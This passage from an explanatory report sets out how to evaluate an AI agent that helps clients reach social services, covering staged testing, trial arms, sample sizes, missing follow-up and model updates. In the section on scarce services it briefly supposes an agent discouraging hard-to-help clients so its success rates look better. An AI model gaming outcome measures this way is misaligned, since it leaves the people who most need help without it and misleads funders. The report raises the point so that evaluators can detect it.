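| Supervised use | Enrolling clients in a trial, with lighter checks on actions that workers rarely correct | Whether clients did better because of the agent |
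| Randomised trial | Offering the agent to similar clients in similar places | Whether the result holds elsewhere, or for a very different version |

Simulation is well suited to testing how an agent handles out-of-date listings, missed deadlines, final refusals and Saturday-night emergencies. Common faults show up quickly, but finding rare ones takes many cases. If an agent handles n independent cases without a fault, its true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), written with 30 experts for projects in poorer countries, sets a minimum of 30 to 50 example interactions for testing the AI system itself. An agent with a perfect score on 50 cases could still fail 6% of the time, or 60 times a month in a service with 1,000 clients. Lowering that limit to one client a month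 would take 3,000 faultless cases, and the result would hold only if the simulated clients resembled the real ones.

In a replay, developers give the agent a past case as it stood on a particular day, with the notes and directory available then, and ask what it would do next. Reviewers compare the answer with what the worker did and what happened afterwards. They can see, for example, that the agent would have chosen a fund that had already closed, or that it didn't notice ten days without a reply. Developers have to remove all later notes first so the agent can't read how the case ended.

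Replaying past cases is much less informative when the agent does something the worker didn't. Suppose the agent chooses the same service as the worker in 600 of 1,000 cases, and 240 of those 600 clients got help. Nobody knows what the agent's choices would have led to in the other 400. The 40% success rate is a poor guide to those cases, since the agent and the worker may have agreed mainly on the easy ones. If the agent asks the client something the worker never asked, the file contains no answer.

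A shadow run avoids part of this problem by using current cases. The agent works alongside staff, and its outputs go into a log, but no one acts on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses in health care. Evaluators could phone services on the same day the agent recommends them, which they can't do for a case from last year.

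Supervised use is the first stage at which the agent affects clients. Tech Policy Press' *Four Ways to Ensure Ethical Experimentation with AI in the Public Sector* describes a benefits project whose first users were navigators, because they could judge whether the answers were accurate. Nava Labs' *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools* describes an agent that helps caseworkers in Riverside County, California, with benefit applications. The agent fills in what it can from the county's case records, and the caseworker corrects the draft. The agent can't decide eligibility, and only a caseworker can submit the form.

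An early version of the agent answered "No" to a question about whether the client was homeless because there was a mailing address on file. Caseworkers spotted the mistake, which was to assume that a client lives at their mailing address. The form now shows which answers the agent copied from the records and which it inferred. Nava Labs also advises teams to write down what counts as a pass or a fail before they build the agent, which makes it harder to lower the standard later.

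Workers won't catch every error in the agent's drafts, so evaluators should measure how many they miss. Evaluators could tell workers that known errors will be planted at some point, plant 40 among the drafts, and remove any that remain before submission. If workers find 30 of the 40, their detection rate is 75%. If they also correct 15 real errors per 100 drafts, those drafts probably contained about 20 (15 / 0.75), and workers missed about five. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

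Clients might have improved without the agent, as in the Camden trial, so a fall in unmet needs during supervised use would not be evidence that the agent worked. The worker's corrections also make the agent look safer than it would be alone.

### The four arms of the trial

An arm is a group of participants who all get the same version of a service. The trial would randomly assign clients to one of four:

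- a list of services tailored to their needs
- the list and an AI agent
- the list and a human navigator
- the list and a navigator who uses the agent

Comparing the first two arms shows what the agent adds to a good list. The third arm shows whether navigators in this area add anything, which is worth checking given the Accountable Health Communities trial. The fourth arm tests having the agent do paperwork and reminders while a person deals with the client, which is the use many services would probably prefer.

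The comparison between a list and a navigator has a useful precedent. In *Effects of In-Person Assistance vs Personalized Written Resources About Social Services*, Gottlieb, Adler and colleagues (2020) randomised 611 families at a children's urgent care clinic in San Francisco. Half got a tailored resource sheet. The other half got the sheet and a trained volunteer navigator, who helped with forms and appointments and contacted them every two weeks for up to three months. Six months later, the average number of social problems had fallen from 4.0 to 2.7 with the sheet alone and from 4.4 to 2.6 with a navigator. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

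The sheet in that trial was unusually good. It drew on what navigators in a similar hospital programme had learned, highlighted services for the family's three main concerns, and named a person to contact where possible. So even families without a navigator benefited from some of a navigator's knowledge. An evaluation of an agent has to describe its list just as exactly and give every arm the same one, because an outdated list would make the agent look better than it is.

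A weaker comparison can answer a different question. *Community navigation intervention for social needs in patients with abnormal mammography* describes a planned trial with patients much like the client with the lung scan. In one group, 211 calls each patient within 48 hours, matches her with services and calls again at two weeks. The other group gets only 211's contact details. This is a fair test of whether 211 should make the first call, but if the first group does better, the result won't show how much of the difference came from the match and how much from the second call.

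All four arms include a list, so this trial couldn't show what the list itself achieves. Both groups in San Francisco improved, and Gottlieb and colleagues couldn't tell how much they would have improved anyway. A service that doubts the value of its list could add a fifth arm with only a helpline number, but the trial would then need more participants.

Staff should ask each client what she needs, and which need matters most to her, before a computer assigns her to a trial arm. Anyone in immediate danger would go straight to a worker and stay out of the trial. The analysis should count everyone else in the arm she was assigned to, even if she never replies to the agent. In San Francisco, 45 of the 309 families assigned to a navigator had no contact after the first visit. Leaving such families out would compare the most willing clients in one arm with all the clients in the other.

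### What the trial should count

The main outcome would be the share of clients who received help with the need they ranked first within 30 days of assignment. If help with any need counted, an agent could get credit for arranging groceries for a client whose first need was keeping the electricity on. The 30 days have to start at assignment, because starting at the referral would give an agent that took three weeks to make one an extra three weeks.

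Where possible, and if the client agrees, the provider rather than the agent should confirm that she received the help. If the service keeps no records, an interviewer who doesn't know which study arm she is in would ask her.

| Other outcome | How to measure it | For the client with the lung scan |
|---|---|---|
| Need resolved | The same question at 90 days | The power is on and nothing is overdue |
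| Client's time | A short diary or interview, plus call and chat logs | Hours spent on forms, on hold, travelling and talking to the agent |
| Harm | The same questions and record checks in every arm | A missed scan, a disconnection, or a relative who learned about the scan from a message |
| Results for the worst-off group | Help received in groups named before the trial | Whether clients without a smartphone got help as often as others |
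| Cost | Software, staff time and handovers | What it cost to get her the ride |

Checks for harm have to be the same for clients who use the agent and clients who get only a list. An agent logs every message, while a client with only a list may have nobody to tell when something goes wrong, so unequal checks could make the agent look more dangerous simply because its mistakes are recorded. Measures of single steps, such as how many recommended services had room or how often the agent respected a refusal, can help explain the result. If the agent finds services with room but no more clients get help than with the list, the problem lies in a later step.

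Cost per additional person helped is the extra cost of an arm divided by the extra share of people it helps. The figures below are invented.

| Arm | Cost per client | Clients helped per 100 | Cost per additional person helped, compared with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | $5 | 36 | – |
| List and agent | $25 | 42 | $333 |
| List and navigator | $125 | 44 | $1,500 |
| List and navigator using the agent | $85 | 45 | $889 |

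Here the agent alone is the cheapest way to help more people. But a service that already has the agent could help another three people per 100 by adding navigators who use it. Helping each of those three people would cost $2,000 (the extra $60 per client divided by 0.03). Whether that is too much depends on what they need, since $2,000 is a lot more reasonable for getting someone a cancer diagnosis than a food parcel.

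### How many people the trial needs

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect the trial is meant to detect. For Missouri's 211 callers, a rise from the 36% who got help to about 44% is roughly the most an agent could achieve by fixing missed contacts alone. For two arms of equal size, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no effect. The value 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary by chance from one client to the next. With p₁ = 0.36 and p₂ = 0.44, this gives

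n = 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.2464) / 0.0064 ≈ 584

If a quarter of participants drop out, each arm has to start with 779 people (584 / 0.75), or 3,116 across the four arms. That dropout rate is realistic, since Gottlieb and colleagues lost 27.8% of their families even though they paid $50 for each interview. They also enrolled only 611 of the 724 families they had planned for because they ran short of money.

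Halving the difference a trial needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of people required, so detecting a rise from 36% to 40% takes about 2,300 per arm, before allowing for people lost to follow-up. Showing that the agent is nearly as good as a navigator takes a similar number. With 584 people in each arm and 44% helped in both, the difference has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so the agent could be helping five fewer people per hundred even though the result is "no significant difference". To have an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of more than four points, the trial would need about 2,400 people per arm.

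Comparing four arms on many outcomes also makes chance findings more likely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study with 12 outcomes and four subgroups. If the AI had no effect, those 48 tests would produce an average of 2.4 false positives at a 0.05 significance threshold. Evaluators should therefore name one main comparison beforehand, preferably the agent and list against the list alone, and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

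If one client in ten struggles with software, an arm of 584 contains about 58 such people. That is enough to detect a drop from 60% to 30%, which takes about 40 per arm by the formula and is the loss that a good average hid in the earlier phone line example. The trial would miss many smaller losses, because the margin of error with 58 people per arm is about 18 points. Evaluators can enrol extra people from groups they expect to do badly. They shouldn't search dozens of groups afterwards for the worst one, because some group will always look bad by chance.

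Finding enough willing participants may be the hardest part. *Identifying at-risk individuals for diseases of despair* reports that 37% of invited 211 callers in Pennsylvania agreed to a health screening by phone. In an earlier trial with Missouri's 211 line, 48% of those invited completed a cancer risk assessment. At those rates, a service would have to invite 6,500 to 8,400 callers to enrol 3,116. Callers might be more willing to join a trial that concerns the problem they rang about, or less willing if a computer decides whether they speak to a person.

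### When clients can't be found afterwards

Enrolling more people to make up for drop-outs restores the trial's precision, but it can't reveal what happened to those who left. Suppose interviewers reach 60% of clients, and half of those report that they received help. Out of 1,000 clients, 300 are known to have got help, 300 are known not to have, and 400 are unknown. If none of the 400 got help, the true rate is 30%. If all of them did, it is 70%. Where r is the share reached and h the share of those who got help,

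lowest possible rate = r × h

highest possible rate = r × h + (1 − r)

The gap between the two extremes is always 1 − r, here 40 points, no matter how many people the trial enrols. Either extreme is unlikely, but the direction of the error is hard to guess because a client who goes silent may have succeeded or may be in trouble.

The San Francisco trial shows how much results can depend on the way families lost to follow-up are counted. Gottlieb and colleagues report that 63.6% of caregivers with only a resource sheet, and 61.8% of those with a navigator, said their main problem was no longer an issue. These are percentages of everyone randomised, so they count each family lost to follow-up as still having the problem. Among the families who gave an answer, the shares were 85% (192 of 225) and 88% (191 of 216), which puts the navigator group slightly ahead. If every missing family had solved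 its problem, the shares would be 89% and 92%. The data don't establish an advantage for either group, but "about six in ten" and "nearly nine in ten" would give a reader very different ideas of how families fared.

The danger is greater with an AI agent, because regular messages may make its clients easier to find. Suppose interviewers reach 75% of the agent's clients and 60% of the clients given only a list, and half of those reached in each group have had help. If evaluators count missing people as not helped, the measured rates of help are 37.5% and 30%. The agent appears to add 7.5 percentage points, almost the whole effect the trial was designed to detect, when it may only have kept phone numbers up to date.

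Evaluators can fill in many of the missing outcomes from providers' records. If the records cover 300 of the 400 unknown cases, and 90 of those clients got help, the possible range for the share of clients helped shrinks from 30–70% to 39–49%. Evaluators should publish this range for each arm, along with their best estimate and how they arrived at it.

### What official and professional guidance asks for

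Cressman's playbook for state and local agencies (Urban Institute, August 2026) is written for people who build agents for non-experts to use, not for organisations that simply buy a general tool such as ChatGPT for their staff. It has four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. There are separate guides for agents that serve staff and agents that serve the public. Cressman asks small teams that can't meet every goal to put the agent's main risks first, document what they have not addressed and why, and plan how to close the gaps.

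These principles fit the staged design well. Supervised use depends on oversight, and an audit trail lets reviewers find conversations in which the agent ignored a refusal. But "measure success" lets each agency define success. An agency could count completed applications, score well, and never learn whether the benefits arrived. A trial with help received as its main outcome is one demanding way to apply the first principle. A federal website for agencies that run TANF, the US cash assistance programme, lists Cressman's playbook as a resource for deciding where human review remains essential.

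The Center for Global Development's playbook comes closest to this section's design. Its four levels cover whether the system works as intended, whether people use it, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves their lives. The last level requires a comparison group, enough people to study important subgroups, cost data, and one fixed version of the product or a limited number of versions. The playbook also warns against measuring proxies instead of true outcomes. In December 2026, the Center's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduced case studies of organisations that had worked through these questions.

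Unlike the four stages, its second level treats repeated use as a sign of success. That makes sense for a tutoring app, but a client who returns to a navigation agent six times may have six needs, or one need that the agent keeps failing to meet.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, asks evaluators to consider experiments first, evaluate in stages, say what each stage can show, and look for different effects in different groups. But its invented example of a public chatbot uses user satisfaction and the number of calls to a help centre as the main outcomes. Satisfaction rises, calls fall, and the evaluators conclude that the chatbot contributed to both. Calls would also fall if people wrongly believed the chatbot had filed their application. The guidance uses a better outcome, hospital admissions, in an example about lung patients.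 The UK government (2026) now also expects evaluators to register their plans in advance, in proportion to the project, which would make it harder to swap outcomes after seeing the results.

Other guidance covers parts of the process. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI Ready An Evaluation Guide for Health and Human Services Agencies* (2024) is for judging early proposals and, according to the Center, doesn't replace continued evaluation. *Agentic AI*, from the US health AI coalition CHAI, offers methods and measures for testing agents. In the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI*, a speaker, McNeese, advises organisations to try AI in one part of their work first, and then adopt, refine or abandon it. Agencies can easily neglect the option of abandoning an AI system once they have signed a contract for it.

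Guidance also differs on when a trial is appropriate. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* warns funders against demanding impact evaluations too early. This is right for an agent that still loses applications, because a trial would mostly measure faults that developers could have found with simulated clients. The warning is a weaker reason to delay a trial of a service that already reaches thousands of people. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* points out that if benchmark scores don't reliably predict how agents behave in use, the evidence needed to certify those agents is still missing.

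### Trials that outlast their models

A trial can take longer than the useful life of the model it tests. A service that enrols 300 clients a month would need more than ten months to fill four arms, then another three to collect the last outcomes. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median age of models in randomised trials was 21 months, and that only half of the trials specified the model version. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), which examined 40 studies and other records, found that the newest model named was typically about nine months old when the work appeared.

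Freezing the agent for the whole trial makes the result easier to interpret but could leave clients with an inferior version. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (2015) suggests testing the principles behind a digital service while its software improves. For a navigation agent, the principles might be that it checks each service before recommending it, follows up until the provider answers, stops when the client refuses, and hands urgent cases to a person. Developers could then update the model during the trial without changing these principles.

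Evaluators have to set the rules for changing the agent before the trial begins. A new model might enter only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of simulated and past cases, makes no new kind of serious error during two weeks of shadow running, and starts on a recorded date. Letting the agent submit forms without a worker's approval would change the service and require a new trial. Because clients join all four arms throughout the trial, evaluators can compare the agent and the list separately before and after each update.

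This remedy can make the results hard to interpret. If the first version added three points and the last added 13, an average of eight would describe neither, and each period may contain too few people for a firm result. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that evaluators can reuse task definitions and scoring rules after an update, but they need new evidence for claims about the outputs when the tested system changes materially. Material changes to an agent include a new prompt or a new way of searching the directory.

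Starting with two arms, the list alone and the list plus the agent, would cut enrolment to about five months. Another option is to run shorter, repeated trials, which *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes for school software, together with careful version records, because models change faster than the teaching methods they support. Short trials suit quick outcomes, such as whether a client sends a missing document after a reminder, but a trial of housing help would take at least as long as the wait for housing.

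Some findings also still apply after the tested models are replaced. If clients in every arm fail to get assistance because the fund is empty, a newer model is unlikely to change that.

### Scarce services and easy clients

When clients compete for the same fund, a trial that randomises individuals can show a benefit even if the agent only shifts money to its own clients from those in the control group. *Effects of In-Person Navigation to Address Family Social Needs* randomised by clinic day when it compared navigators with written resources, which spares staff from treating two families in one waiting room differently. Randomising by day doesn't remove the competition, because clients seen on different days still apply to the same fund.

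Evaluators can instead randomise whole areas with separate services, such as counties, and compare how many people in each received help. The UK guidance suggests randomising the date on which people get access, so every county could eventually have the agent. But area trials need more people than trials that randomise individuals, because clients in the same county resemble each other. If m is the number of clients per county and ρ is the share of variation in outcomes that lies between counties, the sample must be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. With 50 clients per county and ρ = 0.02, this factor is 1.98, so each arm would need about 1,160 people in 24 counties, before any losses.

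Evaluators can measure the displacement directly by randomizing both counties and clients. They offer the agent to a quarter of clients in some counties and three-quarters in others. If clients who get only a list receive less help in the counties where more people have the agent, some of the agent's apparent benefit is help that those clients would otherwise have received. This design will still miss competition for a statewide grant, which crosses county lines.

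A service judged by outcome targets can improve its figures by choosing clients who are easy to help. At Missouri's success rates of 67% for food requests and 17% for housing requests, a service with equal numbers of each could raise its overall rate from 42% to 57% by discouraging people who need housing until 80% of its requests were for food.

In the trial itself, random assignment after enrolment mostly prevents an agent from improving its results by favouring easier clients. The incentive to do so comes afterwards, when a funder pays for results. The funder can ask for success rates by type of need and apply them to a fixed mix of clients, such as last year's. It can also count everyone who contacted the service, including those the agent discouraged in its first message. These measures help only with differences that appear in the records, so an agent could still favour housing clients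 with good credit and patient landlords if the records don't include those details.

### When follow-up becomes a burden

Follow-up calls can intrude on clients who have already had too many calls from offices. *Implementing a successful patient navigation program for follow-up colonoscopy* describes a protocol that allowed up to 18 attempts to call a patient within 30 days, with up to three in one day. Those calls offered help with a possible cancer, which may justify persistence. An evaluator who wants a questionnaire filled in has much less reason to keep calling. An evaluator's call could also put a client at risk if a violent partner answers.

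Clients should be able to choose how evaluators contact them and how often, and to leave the study without losing the service. With a client's permission, evaluators can replace some interviews by checking with the utility or hospital, though the client may find that more intrusive than a phone call. Follow-up has to be the same in every arm of the study, since asking about a scan may remind someone to book it.

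Evaluators can also pursue a random sample of the missing people instead of all of them. In the example with 1,000 clients, 400 did not respond after the usual few attempts. Suppose the evaluators choose 100 of these at random and stop calling the other 300. They offer the 100 a payment or a home visit and reach 80, of whom 24 got help. Depending on what happened to the 20 still missing, between 24 and 44 of the 100 got help. Scaled up to all 400, that is 96 to 176 people. With the 300 people already known to have gotten help, the total is 396 to 476, or about 40% to 48% of all clients, plus some sampling error. Without the follow-up, the range was 30% to 70%.
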